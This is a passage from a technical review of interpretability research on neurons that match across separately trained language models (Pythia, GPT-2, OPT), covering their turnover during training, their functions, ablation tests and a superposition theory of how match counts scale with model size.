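These results suggest that the number of matched neurons may peak early because all the seeds first learn the same simple facts about individual tokens and develop many similar neurons for them. Some of these neurons would then take on other functions as the models learned to use context, and stop matching. The within-token shuffle could test this. If the explanation is right, matches at step 1,000 should keep more of their correlation after the shuffle than matches at the end of training.

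The explanation is incomplete, though, because outputs converge and then diverge at all five sizes, but the number of matched neurons peaks at step 1,000 only in the 160M and 410M models. The 14M count dips slightly between steps 1,000 and 10,000, while the 31M and 70M counts rise. The smaller models may have peaked at a step that Dravid and colleagues didn't sample, because they measured nothing between steps 0 and 1,000 or between 1,000 and 10,000. For the same reason, the true peak in the larger models could come before or after step 1,000, and could be higher than the measured 9,770. EleutherAI saved the models at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps, so the matches could be counted at more steps.

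The early matches may also be more weakly correlated than the later ones. Mutual matching would count 9,770 pairs whether their correlations were weak or strong. Counting only the pairs above a fixed correlation at each checkpoint would show whether there is still a peak.

By the end of training, the predictions of larger models agree more closely across seeds, while those of the smallest models differ about as much as they did at the start. The share of matched neurons, however, falls from 16.8% at 14M to 5.3% at 410M. Two models can make more similar predictions while a smaller share of their neurons match, which is a good reason not to use that share as a measure of how similar two models are overall.

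### Whether the same neurons stay matched

The number of matching neurons could stay steady even if many neurons lost their partners while others gained them. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, measured this turnover in the same five GPT2-small runs that Gurnee and colleagues used. They computed excess correlations on 5 million tokens after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps (25%, 50% and 75% of training), and also varied the threshold. The shares are averages over the comparisons between models.

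| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

The share of universal neurons grows by about a fifth over this period at every threshold, mostly in the first half. Nandan and colleagues conclude that universal neurons emerge early. Their data support this only loosely, because 83% of the final share at the 0.5 threshold was already present at the first checkpoint. Most of the increase happened before then, in the first quarter of training, which the Pythia checkpoints cover better.

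Persistence is the fraction of neurons universal at one checkpoint that are still universal at a later one. Measuring it requires no matching between checkpoints, because each neuron keeps its position in the network throughout a training run. More than 80% stayed universal, compared with the roughly 5% expected if universal neurons were chosen at random at each checkpoint. The rate was above 90% in the last two of the twelve layers, lowest around layers 2 to 5, and higher again in the first layers.

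These rates imply that roughly 15% to 32% of the neurons that are universal at 200,000 steps were not universal at 100,000. The low figure assumes that all of the earlier universal neurons persisted. The high figure assumes that exactly 80% did, in which case they would make up 3.8% of all neurons and the new ones 1.8%. Part of this turnover is probably trivial, since a neuron whose excess correlation falls from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as lost.

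A neuron can also stay universal while the neuron it matches changes. It counts as universal at a checkpoint if any neuron in the other model correlates strongly enough with it, so it could match one near-duplicate at 100,000 steps and another at 200,000. Knowing how often the same pair persists would be more useful for carrying labels from one model to another.

The number of matches grows during training in GPT2-small but barely changes in Pythia-160M, which has 3,186 at step 25,000 and 3,173 at step 100,000. The different matching rules may explain this. If most pairs have formed by a quarter of the way through training and then become more closely correlated, more of them will pass a fixed threshold, while the number of mutual nearest neighbours will stay about the same. Alternatively, GPT-2 models may develop shared neurons more slowly than Pythia models. Applying both rules to the same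 Pythia checkpoints would help show which explanation is right.

### What a small universal set can mean

With a threshold of 0.5, Nandan and colleagues find that 5.71% of neurons match in GPT2-small, while Gurnee and colleagues find 4.16% for the same set of runs. Nandan and colleagues used less text and stopped at 75% of training. They also applied the threshold to each pair of models separately, whereas Gurnee and colleagues applied it to each neuron's average across the four other models. For example, a neuron with excess correlations of 0.56, 0.52, 0.46 and 0.42 has an average of 0.49, so Gurnee and colleagues would reject it. Nandan and colleagues would accept it in two of the four comparisons, which would add half a neuron to the average count. Counting by pairs can also make a neuron with an average just above 0.5 count as less than one, but more neurons are just below the threshold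 than just above it, so this method tends to raise the share.

The threshold has a larger effect. At 300,000 steps, lowering it from 0.6 to 0.5 raises the share of universal neurons from 2.41% to 5.71%, and lowering it to 0.4 raises the share to 11.33%. In a model with 36,864 neurons, that is about 890, 2,100 and 4,200 universal neurons. The 0.5 threshold falls within a continuous range, since 8.9% of neurons lie between 0.4 and 0.6, far more than lie above 0.6. If universal neurons were a separate kind, one would expect a gap in the distribution, and moving the threshold within that gap would hardly change the count.

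Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons differ from the rest, for example by firing less often. But these differences could grow gradually with excess correlation, and comparing two groups can't show whether the change is gradual or sharp.

One can instead choose a threshold to suit the purpose. The square of the correlation is the share of variance in one neuron's activation that a linear prediction from the other explains. A neuron with a baseline of 0.25 needs a correlation above 0.75 to count as universal, so its partner explains at least 56% of its variance. That might be enough to suggest a label for the partner, but substituting one neuron's activations for the other's would require a much closer match. Someone looking for any sign of common structure could reasonably use a threshold below 0.5, as long as they still subtract the baseline.

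With any of these choices, most neurons in every fully trained pair of models have no match. Even in the 14M model, which has the highest share of matched neurons, 83% are unmatched. Gurnee and colleagues take their low percentages as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does, and a threshold of 0.4 would not have weakened that argument much. However, switching off the small set of universal neurons changes GPT-2's predictions far more than switching off all the others.

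The 1 to 5% figure is therefore the share of neurons with a close counterpart by one strict standard. The other neurons may still have something in common across seeds.

Comparisons across sizes need a baseline counted by the same rule as the new matches. Suppose a researcher finds that 1,000 neurons in Pythia-160M have mutual nearest neighbours in Pythia-410M. The right baseline is the 3,156 mutual matches between two seeds of Pythia-160M, so the larger model shares less than a third as many neurons with Pythia-160M as a second seed does. If the researcher used the 464 universal neurons instead, which were counted by a different rule, the larger model would wrongly appear to share more than a second seed.

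## What matched neurons respond to and whether they do the same job

The number of matches doesn't show what the matched neurons detect or what they do when they fire. Two neurons that fire on the same text may affect their models' output differently, and checking this requires tests other than correlation. So far, researchers have mostly run these tests on one model at a time.

### What universal neurons fire on

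Gurnee and colleagues inspected many universal neurons by hand, then wrote several hundred automatic tests to classify them. The tests use yes-or-no labels from the vocabulary and from spaCy, a program that marks parts of speech and grammatical roles. Each label's score is the share of the neuron's variance that it explains. If $v$ is the neuron's activation, $y$ is the label and $\beta$ is the share of tokens labelled yes, the score is

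$$1-\frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=0)+\beta\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

If a label applies to 2% of tokens, and a neuron fires at constant strength on half of those tokens and no others, the score is about 0.5.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Single token | Fires on one word or piece of a word, such as "an" |
| Letter | Fires most on a letter by itself, and less on tokens that begin with it |
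| Previous token | Fires when the token before contains a comma |
| Position | Activation depends on how far into the passage the token is |
| Syntax | Fires on negation |
| Subject matter | Fires on places in Canada |

Single-token neurons are mostly in the first two layers. Letter neurons are a special case, and 18 of the 26 English letters have at least one universal letter neuron. Previous-token neurons are most common in layers 4 to 6 and position neurons in layers 0 to 2, while syntax neurons occur throughout the network.

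Single-token neurons are odd because the input layer already gives each token its own vector. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons extend that vector, giving the model more room for information about the token. Position neurons are odd in GPT-2 for the same reason, since it already learns a vector for each position. Pythia has no position vectors and encodes position inside its attention blocks, so it may not have counterparts to GPT-2's position neurons.

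The list favours properties that software can label. To label subject matter, Gurnee and colleagues had to rely on each document's source and on topics from a statistical model. They say this leaves many interpretable neurons unclassified.

### Large weights and rare firing

In two GPT-2 models and Pythia-160M, Gurnee and colleagues also found that universal neurons usually have large input and output weights and a large negative constant $b_j$ compared with other neurons in the same layer. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them probably improves the model's predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. The negative constant makes the neuron fire rarely. If $b_j$ is −3, for example, $\mathbf{w}_j\cdot\mathbf{x}$ has to exceed 3 before the activation is positive.

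The neurons that fire most often have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, so when they fire they reduce the part of the hidden state that activated them. Most are in the first quarter of the network, and they generally aren't universal.

We would expect a neuron that detects a single feature to fire rarely and strongly, but the matching criterion may account for part of the pattern. A neuron that follows a broad trend in its layer also correlates well with random blends of that layer. If this baseline correlation is above 0.5, the neuron's excess correlation can't reach 0.5 even with a perfect partner.

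### Firing on the same text with different effects

To estimate what a neuron does to the output, Gurnee and colleagues multiply its output weights by the unembedding matrix $\mathbf{W}_U$, which converts the final hidden state into a score (a logit) for every token:

$$\mathbf{e}_j=\mathbf{W}_U\mathbf{w}_{\text{out},j}$$

The result has one entry per token in the vocabulary. A positive entry means the neuron makes that token more likely when it fires.

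Nearly all universal neurons in the later layers of GPT2-medium show one of three patterns. Prediction neurons raise the scores of a related set of tokens, such as whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. Suppression neurons lower the scores of a related set, such as all tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. Partition neurons divide the vocabulary in two. For example, one raises the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the scores of the rest.

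Suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the scores of years tends to fire just before years, and a neuron that raises them presumably does too. Gurnee and colleagues think the model combines many such neurons to get a better-calibrated estimate of whether a year comes next. A year-raising neuron in one model could therefore correlate strongly with a year-lowering neuron in another, even though they have opposite effects.

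Within one family, such cases would be easy to check for by correlating the two neurons' $\mathbf{e}_j$ vectors over the tokens. Each vector has one entry per token and all Pythia models share a vocabulary, so the vectors can be compared even though a Pythia-160M neuron has 768 output weights and a Pythia-410M neuron has 1,024. The correlation would be near 1 for a pair with the same direct effect and near −1 for a pair with opposite effects. No published study appears to have done this for matched neurons from models of different sizes.

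Some evidence suggests that the same roles recur across model sizes. In GPT2-medium, prediction neurons become more common after the middle of the network, and suppression neurons outnumber them near the end. Gurnee and colleagues found largely the same pattern in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. But this pattern describes whole populations of neurons and doesn't show that any particular neuron has a counterpart in another model.

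The vector $\mathbf{e}_j$ also leaves out a neuron's effects through later layers. In GPT2-medium, for example, one layer-4 neuron makes an attention head in the next layer attend more to the start of the text, which weakens the head's output. Detecting this effect from the neuron's output weights requires comparing them with the head's weights.

Indirect effects matter most for neurons in early layers, and matched neurons can be at very different depths. In one example from Dravid and colleagues, a neuron in the first layer of Pythia-160M matches one in the tenth of GPT-2's 12 layers. Eleven later layers can use the Pythia neuron's output, but only two can use the GPT-2 neuron's. The neurons can therefore hardly play the same part in the computation, even if they fire on exactly the same tokens.

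### Neurons that adjust confidence

For some neurons, the effect on the model's output is much more informative than the text that activates them. Gurnee and colleagues noticed a neuron in the last layer of GPT2-medium that had some of the largest weights in the model but almost no direct effect on the relative scores of tokens. They called it an entropy neuron because changing its activation changed the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how widely the probability is spread across tokens.

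*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how entropy neurons work. Just before the unembedding, LayerNorm divides the hidden state by its standard deviation. Entropy neurons add a large vector in directions that $\mathbf{W}_U$ maps to nearly zero. In GPT-2 Small, these are roughly the last dozen of 768 directions. The added vector raises the standard deviation, so the division shrinks everything else and the logits move closer together. For example, if three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2%. Halving the logits keeps the ranking but makes the model less confident, with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%.

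To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed a neuron's activation at its average and measured the change in the model's loss. They did this once with LayerNorm free to adjust, which gives the total effect, and once with its scale held at the original value, which gives the direct effect. For randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the two effects were about the same. For the entropy neurons, LayerNorm accounted for up to 80% of the total effect.

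One of these neurons becomes more active when a passage repeats. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens of text followed by the same 100 tokens. During the repetition the model became very confident because it could copy what came before. Capping the neuron at its average activation from the first pass reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. A label based only on activations, such as "fires on repeated text", would be partly right but would miss this function.

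Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, though LayerNorm accounted for only about 30 to 40% of their effect. In the same two models they found token-frequency neurons, which move the predictions toward or away from each token's overall frequency in the training data. This is good evidence that both kinds of neuron occur at two sizes within one model family, but it doesn't show that the neurons match, because Stolfo and colleagues didn't correlate activations between models. Models of different sizes are probably overconfident at different points in a text, so two neurons that both lower confidence might fire on different tokens, and correlation would then miss the pair even though they do the same job.

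### Switching matched neurons off

Dravid and colleagues tested whether matched neurons affect a model's performance by switching them off. In Pythia-160M, they set the activations of the 2,672 neurons that match neurons in GPT-2 to zero, which is 7.2% of the model's 36,864 neurons. They then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on the Pile's validation set. As a control, they switched off 2,672 unmatched neurons with the same distribution across layers, in each of five random draws. Switching off the matched neurons raised perplexity far more than switching off the unmatched ones. Dravid and colleagues chart the perplexities but don't give the numbers.

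Controlling for layer is important because every later layer can use the output of early neurons. Nandan and colleagues switched off universal neurons in five GPT-2 Small models, first all together and then one layer at a time. Switching off those in the first layer changed the predictions by far the most, which fits with the concentration of single-token neurons in the first two layers.

Nandan and colleagues report that switching off all the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, while switching off all the non-universal ones changed them very little. They found the same with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, but give these effects only in charts. The result for non-universal neurons is hard to believe as described, because they make up about 94% of the total at the 0.5 threshold and removing them would disable most of the model's feed-forward computation. Nandan and colleagues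 also call them "control" neurons, so they may have switched off only a sample of them, but they don't give its size. The experiment on Pythia-160M is stronger evidence because it removed equal numbers of matched and unmatched neurons.

That experiment still doesn't control for the size of the neurons' weights. If the matched neurons in Pythia-160M have large output weights, as universal neurons do, switching them off removes more from the hidden state than switching off the same number of typical neurons. Comparing them with a control group of neurons that add as much to the hidden state on average would show whether matched neurons matter for any other reason.

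If switching neurons off makes a model's predictions worse, they are important to that model, but their partners in another model may not do the same thing. For example, one neuron might raise the scores of years while its partner lowers them. Removing either could make its own model's predictions worse, so both would count as important. Switching off thousands of neurons together is also weak evidence about any one pair, because a small fraction of them could cause most of the damage.

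### One neuron as a JavaScript filter

Dravid and colleagues tested what a single matched neuron detects by using it to pick out code in one programming language. They used CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions in six languages. Its training set has 58,025 JavaScript functions containing about 16 million tokens, or 6% of the total.

Dravid and colleagues chose the neuron before looking at this collection. A language model labelled neurons in Pythia-6.9B based on the Pile passages that activated them most. Among the matched neurons labelled as related to JavaScript, they took the one with the highest average normalised activation on its top 20 passages. It is in layer 16, and its partner is in OPT-6.7B. They chose a control by applying the same rule to the unmatched neurons in layer 16.

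They then scored every function by the neuron's average activation over the function's tokens and kept the highest-scoring functions until they had 16 million tokens. The F1 score combines the share of selected functions that are JavaScript with the share of JavaScript functions that were selected, and a perfect score is 1. Finally, they trained GPT2-1.5B further on each selection and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript code. Before this training, its perplexity on that code was 6.73.

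| How the functions were selected | F1 | Perplexity after training |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Unmatched neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| DSIR | 0.83 | – |
| Asking Pythia-6.9B to name the language | 0.98 | – |
| Matched neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| True JavaScript labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

DSIR is an existing method that finds text with word sequences similar to those in a set of examples. The matched neuron did better than DSIR and needed no JavaScript examples. It did as well as prompting the whole model and was twice as fast, because the computation can stop at layer 16 of 32. The unmatched neuron also selected a lot of code in other languages, especially PHP.

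The result shows that at least one matched neuron is an excellent detector of a narrow subject, even on a collection that wasn't used to choose it. It doesn't show how common such neurons are, or that matched neurons are generally better detectors than unmatched ones. The rule favours neurons that fire strongly on their best examples, but these neurons may also fire on other text. The control neuron may detect web code in general, and another unmatched neuron might have done much better. Running the filter with every neuron labelled as JavaScript-related would make it possible to compare the distributions of results for matched and unmatched neurons.

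Dravid and colleagues report using only the Pythia neuron as a filter, so we don't know how well its OPT-6.7B partner picks out JavaScript. Because they only read the neuron's activation, the test also doesn't show how the neuron affects Pythia's output.

### Checking a label on the partner

No study appears to have labelled a neuron in one language model and then tested the label separately on its matched partner. Dravid and colleagues label matched neurons by showing a language model the 20 passages that activate them most, with the activations from all the matched models side by side. The label describes the whole group, so it can't be used to test any one neuron independently.

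*SharedSAE* trains one sparse autoencoder on four models from different families, each with around a billion parameters, so that each unit has a counterpart in every model. It scores the label describing each unit for clarity, which is how reliably text written to fit the label activates the unit. Labels that scored at least 0.9 in one or more models had an average clarity of 0.85 across all four. That average includes the models where the label scored at least 0.9, so the average for the others is somewhat lower.

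The units' effects agreed less well between models. Clarity scores for the same unit in two models correlated at 0.91 to 0.93, depending on how the labels were chosen. The correlation was only 0.37 to 0.46 for faithfulness, which measures whether manipulating the unit moves the output toward the labelled concept. A label can therefore apply in another model even when the unit affects the output differently there. Neurons in separately trained models may agree less on both measures, since training didn't push them to correspond as it did these units.

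A direct test of a matched pair from two Pythia sizes could have four steps:

1. Write a label for the small model's neuron from one sample of text, without looking at its partner.
2. On new text, measure how well the label predicts the partner's activations. Do the same for the partner's closest competitors, for random neurons in its layer, and for the small neuron's match in another seed of the same size. That last score shows how well labels carry over when size doesn't change.
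3. Correlate the direct effects of the two neurons, $\mathbf{e}_j$, over the shared vocabulary.
4. At positions where both neurons fire, set each to its average activation and record how the log-probability of every possible next token changes. Correlate the changes in the two models, and compare the result with that for mismatched pairs.

The fourth step includes effects that pass through later layers or LayerNorm, which the third step misses. It should compare the pattern of the changes, not their size, because other neurons in the larger model may duplicate much of a neuron's function and so reduce the effect of removing it.

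The JavaScript neuron would be a good first case, because CodeSearchNet already has labels for which functions are JavaScript. One could find the neuron's best match in each smaller Pythia model and run the same filter with that match.

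## Why only some neurons match, and how their number grows with size

When two Pythia models of the same size are trained from different seeds, the number of matched neurons rises with model size, but more slowly than the total number of neurons. Dravid and colleagues found the same pattern over a much wider range of sizes, using pairs of models from different families. They explain it with a theory in which features compete for a limited number of neurons.

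### A power law across model families

For each curve, Dravid and colleagues paired models of roughly equal size from two families and counted the neurons that were mutual nearest neighbours on about 10 million tokens from the Pile. Two stricter curves count only neurons with a partner in each of two other families.

| Families | Points on the curve | Smallest models | Largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
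| Pythia, OPT | 6 | Pythia-160M, OPT-125M | Pythia-12B, OPT-13B |
| OPT, Qwen2.5 | 5 | OPT-1.3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | OPT-30B, Qwen2.5-32B |
| Pythia, GPT-2 | 3 | Pythia-160M, GPT2-124M | Pythia-1.4B, GPT2-1.5B |
| Pythia, OPT, Qwen2.5 | 4 | 1.3B to 1.5B | 12B to 14B |
| Pythia, OPT, GPT-2 | 3 | 124M to 160M | 1.3B to 1.5B |

They fitted each curve with a power law,

$$M = cN^{\alpha}$$

where $M$ is the number of matched neurons and $N$ is the average number of neurons in the paired models. The constant $c$ depends on the families, while the exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast matches grow with size. It lies between about 0.5 and 0.7 on all five curves, which cover models with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters.

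Image models with 80 million to 5 billion parameters gave exponents in the same range, except for the DINOv3 family, where the number of matches doesn't rise steadily with size. DINOv3's training adds a constraint that keeps intermediate representations close to their statistics from earlier in training, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how features are arranged among neurons. If so, whether the power law holds depends on the training method.

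The Pythia seeds experiment compared models of different sizes after equal amounts of training text, so more text can't explain why the number of matched neurons grew with size there. The exponent was 1.11 at step 1,000, 0.83 at step 10,000, and about 0.69 from step 25,000 on, ending at 0.68. An exponent above 1 means that larger models have a higher share of matched neurons, so the share falls with size only later in training.

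The power laws fit well, with $R^2$ around 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit), but two of the curves have only three points, and $R^2$ can stay high even when the growth rate varies. For the five Pythia sizes, $R^2$ is 0.99 even though the exponents between neighbouring sizes are 0.59, 0.98, 0.66 and 0.50. An ordinary regression on these five counts gives a 95% confidence interval for the exponent of about 0.56 to 0.81. Growth is clearly slower than proportional, but the data don't determine the exponent precisely or show that it stays constant.

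### What an exponent of 0.68 means

With an exponent of 0.68, a model with ten times as many neurons has $10^{0.68}\approx 4.8$ times as many matches, so the share of neurons that match falls by about half. Doubling the neurons gives 1.6 times as many matches and lowers the share by a fifth.

Small differences in the exponent matter over a wide range of sizes. Pythia-12B has 7.5 times as many neurons as Pythia-410M. Extrapolating the Pythia counts with an exponent of 0.68 gives about 20,000 matches between two seeds of the 12B model, or 2.8% of its neurons. An exponent of 0.50, the value between the two largest sizes measured, gives about 14,000, or 1.9%. Neither prediction can be tested yet, because the released seeds stop at 410M.

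### How features compete for neurons

The theory builds on an earlier account of superposition in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) asked how a small network should divide its dimensions among features of unequal importance. They defined a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it gets, from 0 to 1. In the best allocation, the most important features each get a whole dimension, less important ones share dimensions, and the least important get nothing.

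Sharing a dimension helps only if the first part of a feature's capacity is more valuable than the last. In their model, this depends on the features' kurtosis, which is high when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally very large. Features never share if their kurtosis is 3 (the value for a bell curve) or lower. At a kurtosis of 11, a feature gets its own dimension if its importance is above some cut-off, shares one if its importance is between a fifth of the cut-off and the cut-off, and is ignored below that.

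Dravid and colleagues turn this idea into a prediction about model size, in six steps:

1. Rank the features by importance, meaning how much the model's predictions improve when the feature is easy to read. Assume that the feature at rank $r$ has importance $w_r\propto r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ above 1. (Here $r$ is a rank, not a correlation.) If $\beta$ is 2, the tenth feature is worth a hundredth of the first.
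2. Find the neuron that carries each feature most cleanly. The feature's isolation, $s_r$, is the variance that it contributes to this neuron divided by the variance from everything else.
3. Assume that isolation has logarithmic value, $w_r\log(1+s_r)$. This follows from treating the neuron as a reading of the feature with bell-curve noise. Raising $s_r$ from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 times $w_r$, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 0.10 times $w_r$.
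4. Limit the total isolation to $\sum_r s_r\le\kappa N$, where $\kappa$ is a constant. This follows if the neurons' total variance grows no faster than their number, and each neuron has some minimum amount of noise.
5. Divide the budget so that a little more isolation would be worth the same for every feature that has any. This makes $w_r/(1+s_r)$ equal for all of them, which gives

$$s_r=\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta}-1\quad\text{for } r<r_0,\qquad s_r=0\quad\text{for } r\ge r_0$$

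6. Find the last rank that gets any isolation, $r_0$. The isolation scores add up to roughly a constant times $r_0^{\beta}$, and this total must equal $\kappa N$, so $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$.

Features beyond $r_0$ can still be present in the model, spread so thinly over many neurons that no single neuron represents them well.

A feature's isolation is its ratio of signal to interference. For a feature with isolation $s$ in one model and $s'$ in the other, the correlation formula introduced earlier is $1/\sqrt{(1+1/s)(1+1/s')}$. The correlation is 0.5 when both isolations are 1, and 0.8 when both are 4. Dravid and colleagues count a feature as matched when its isolation exceeds a threshold that they set above 1. The feature then accounts for more than half of its neuron's variance, so two matched features cannot share a neuron. The rank at which isolation falls to the threshold is a fixed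 fraction of $r_0$, so the number of matches also grows as $N^{1/\beta}$.

The table shows an example with $\beta=2$, where $r_0$ is 100 in a small model and 200 in a large one. The correlations are between two models of the same size trained with different random seeds.

| Feature's rank | Isolation, small model | Correlation | Isolation, large model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,999 | 1.00 | 39,999 | 1.00 |
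| 10 | 99 | 0.99 | 399 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.75 | 15 | 0.94 |
| 70 | 1.0 | 0.51 | 7.2 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 141 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

The isolation scores of all features add up to about 16,250 in the small model and 65,400 in the large one, so the large model needs four times as many neurons. But it has only twice as many features with isolation above 1 (141 versus 70), and its share of matched neurons is half the small model's.

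### What happens to the extra neurons

The table also shows that the first feature alone takes about 60% of the total isolation in both models. With $\beta$ at about 1.47, the value that fits Pythia, it would still take more than a third. The share of matched neurons falls because the top features keep taking isolation as the total grows, even though they gain little from it.

This holds only if there is no limit to how clean a neuron can get. Suppose that isolation can't exceed 99, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.99. Once the top features reach that limit, the rest of the isolation budget goes to lower-ranked ones. The small model then has about 640 matched features instead of 70, and the large one has about 2,600. Four times as many neurons now give about four times as many matches, so the share of neurons that match stays constant.

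Scherlis and colleagues limit each feature to at most one dimension. Dravid and colleagues limit the average variance per neuron, but not the variance of any single neuron, so in their theory the top feature's neuron can hold more and more variance as the model grows. Some imbalance is realistic, since universal neurons do have unusually large weights and rare, strong activations. But one neuron's signal seems unlikely to keep growing in proportion to the number of neurons. If real neurons reach a limit, the falling share of matching neurons needs another explanation.

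### Do two models rank features alike?

The theory describes a single model and assumes that another model of the same size would isolate the same features. This assumption holds only if the training data determines which features matter most.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) similarly propose that prediction requires many separate skills, that models learn the most useful ones first, and that larger models learn more of them in the same order. They tested the idea on small networks with 500 artificial tasks of different frequencies. The networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency, but the results were noisier when network width varied than when the amount of data did. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the random starting weights may influence which tasks a network learns.

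Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, found a similar order in language models. They trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text and inserted examples of two invented tasks, comparison and modular addition. The examples ranged in frequency from about 1,000 per training batch to one every ten batches. The models learned tasks in order of frequency, and the larger models learned rare tasks that the smaller ones didn't.

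Both studies support a broadly shared order of learning, but two models could learn the same skill while one stores it in a single neuron and the other spreads it over ten. Differences between seeds probably matter most for features close to the threshold. If two models each isolate 1,000 features but have only 800 in common, at most 800 can match. This would lower the number of matches at every size, but it would change the exponent only if agreement between seeds also changed with size.

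### Related features and shared mixtures

The correlation formula also assumes that features are uncorrelated, but features in text clearly are correlated, since words like "December" and "Christmas" often appear together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied how such correlations affect superposition. They trained small networks to compress and then reconstruct a list of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia text. The networks placed words that occur together close to each other, instead of keeping all the words as separate as possible. The months formed a circle, and "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas".

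This matters for matching because the data then influence which features get mixed together. Suppose two neurons have the same isolation $s$, and the unrelated parts of their activations have a correlation of $q$ with each other. Their total correlation becomes

$$\frac{s+q}{s+1}$$

If $s$ is 0.25, the main feature accounts for only a fifth of each neuron's variance. The original formula, which sets $q$ to zero, gives a correlation of 0.2. If $q$ is 0.5, the correlation is 0.6. Two neurons can therefore match well because they respond to the same cluster of related features, even if neither isolates any one of them. A person might consider such a neuron a monosemantic winter-holiday detector, but under the theory it would be a poorly isolated mixture.

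The evidence from Prieto and colleagues is indirect, because their experiment shows how features are arranged relative to each other but not how a transformer divides them among neurons. The compressed layer has no nonlinearity, so its axes have no special status. The clusters were also clearest when the networks compressed the words into 200 dimensions, weakened at 800, and returned when training penalised large weights.

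Even with uncorrelated features, the theory holds only if each model mixes the remaining features independently. Two neurons' mixtures then overlap only by chance, and the overlap shrinks as the number of features available to mix grows. With an isolation of 1 and 100 such features, chance overlap typically moves the correlation from 0.5 to between 0.45 and 0.55. With only four features, the typical range is 0.25 to 0.75. A search for the best partner would tend to pick pairs whose chance overlap raises their correlation, so the assumption is safest when each neuron mixes a little of many features.

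The simulation by Dravid and colleagues couldn't test either assumption, because they gave the simulated features no correlation and mixed them independently.

### An exponent fitted to the counts

The theory explains why the exponent is below 1, but it doesn't predict its value. An exponent of 0.68 implies that $\beta$ is 1/0.68, or about 1.47, and the range of 0.5 to 0.7 implies values from 2 to 1.43. Since these values are derived from the match counts, an independent measurement of $\beta$ would be a much stronger test.

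Michaud and colleagues make two estimates of how quickly the frequency with which Pythia models use a skill falls with the skill's rank, although frequency is only part of a skill's importance. The first is based on how fast prediction error falls with model size, and implies an exponent of about 1.08. For the second, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted correctly and grouped them by their gradients, which show how training on each token would change the model's weights. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

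If these values of $\beta$ were right, the number of matches would grow with exponents of about 0.92 and 0.81, faster than the observed 0.68. The second estimate is uncertain enough to allow anything from 0.69 to 0.96, so it doesn't rule out the theory, but it provides little support for it.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) raises a problem for the first estimate. In the paper's toy model, when superposition is strong, error falls in inverse proportion to the model's width for a wide range of feature frequencies. If language models work this way, we can't estimate $\beta$ from their error curves. The paper also reports that token frequencies fall with an exponent close to 1. If $\beta$ had that value, the number of matches would grow almost in proportion to the number of neurons.

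Their study does support another part of the theory, the assumption that models remain in superposition as they grow. They examined OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, the same families that Dravid and colleagues used, and found that the vectors for different tokens overlap in all of them. But those vectors belong to the final layer, which scores possible next tokens and has to fit a vocabulary of 50,000 into at most a few thousand dimensions. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), cautions that such measurements support an interpretation of that layer and don't identify what drives scaling in the rest of the network. They provide little evidence about whether the feed-forward neurons have more features than they can isolate.

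A single pair of models would allow a better test of the theory. When both models isolate a feature equally well, the correlation between the feature's two neurons simplifies to $1-(r/r_0)^{\beta}$. One could therefore sort the matched neurons by correlation and estimate $\beta$ from how quickly the correlation falls. With $\beta=1.47$, about a third of the pairs with a correlation above 0.5 should also be above 0.9, whatever the size of the models. The matching procedure already computes these correlations, so the test would need almost no extra computation. Related features could distort the result, but a value far from 1.47 would be evidence against the theory.

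### Matched neurons become more selective

Dravid and colleagues also tested a prediction they call the neuron polarization effect. As models grow, matched neurons should on average become more dominated by a single feature, while the rest remain mixtures of features. In the theory, the average isolation of matched neurons grows with the number of neurons $N$ as $N^{(\beta-1)/\beta}$. With $\beta=1.47$, it roughly doubles when $N$ increases tenfold.

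No one can measure isolation directly in a real model because the true features are unknown, so the team used proxies. For language models, they compared each neuron's output weights with the vector for every token in the vocabulary and calculated the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of the similarities. A high value means the neuron strongly affects a small set of tokens. If a neuron had the same nonzero similarity to 1% of tokens and a similarity of zero to the rest, its excess kurtosis would be about 95, compared with about 5 if it affected 10% of tokens.

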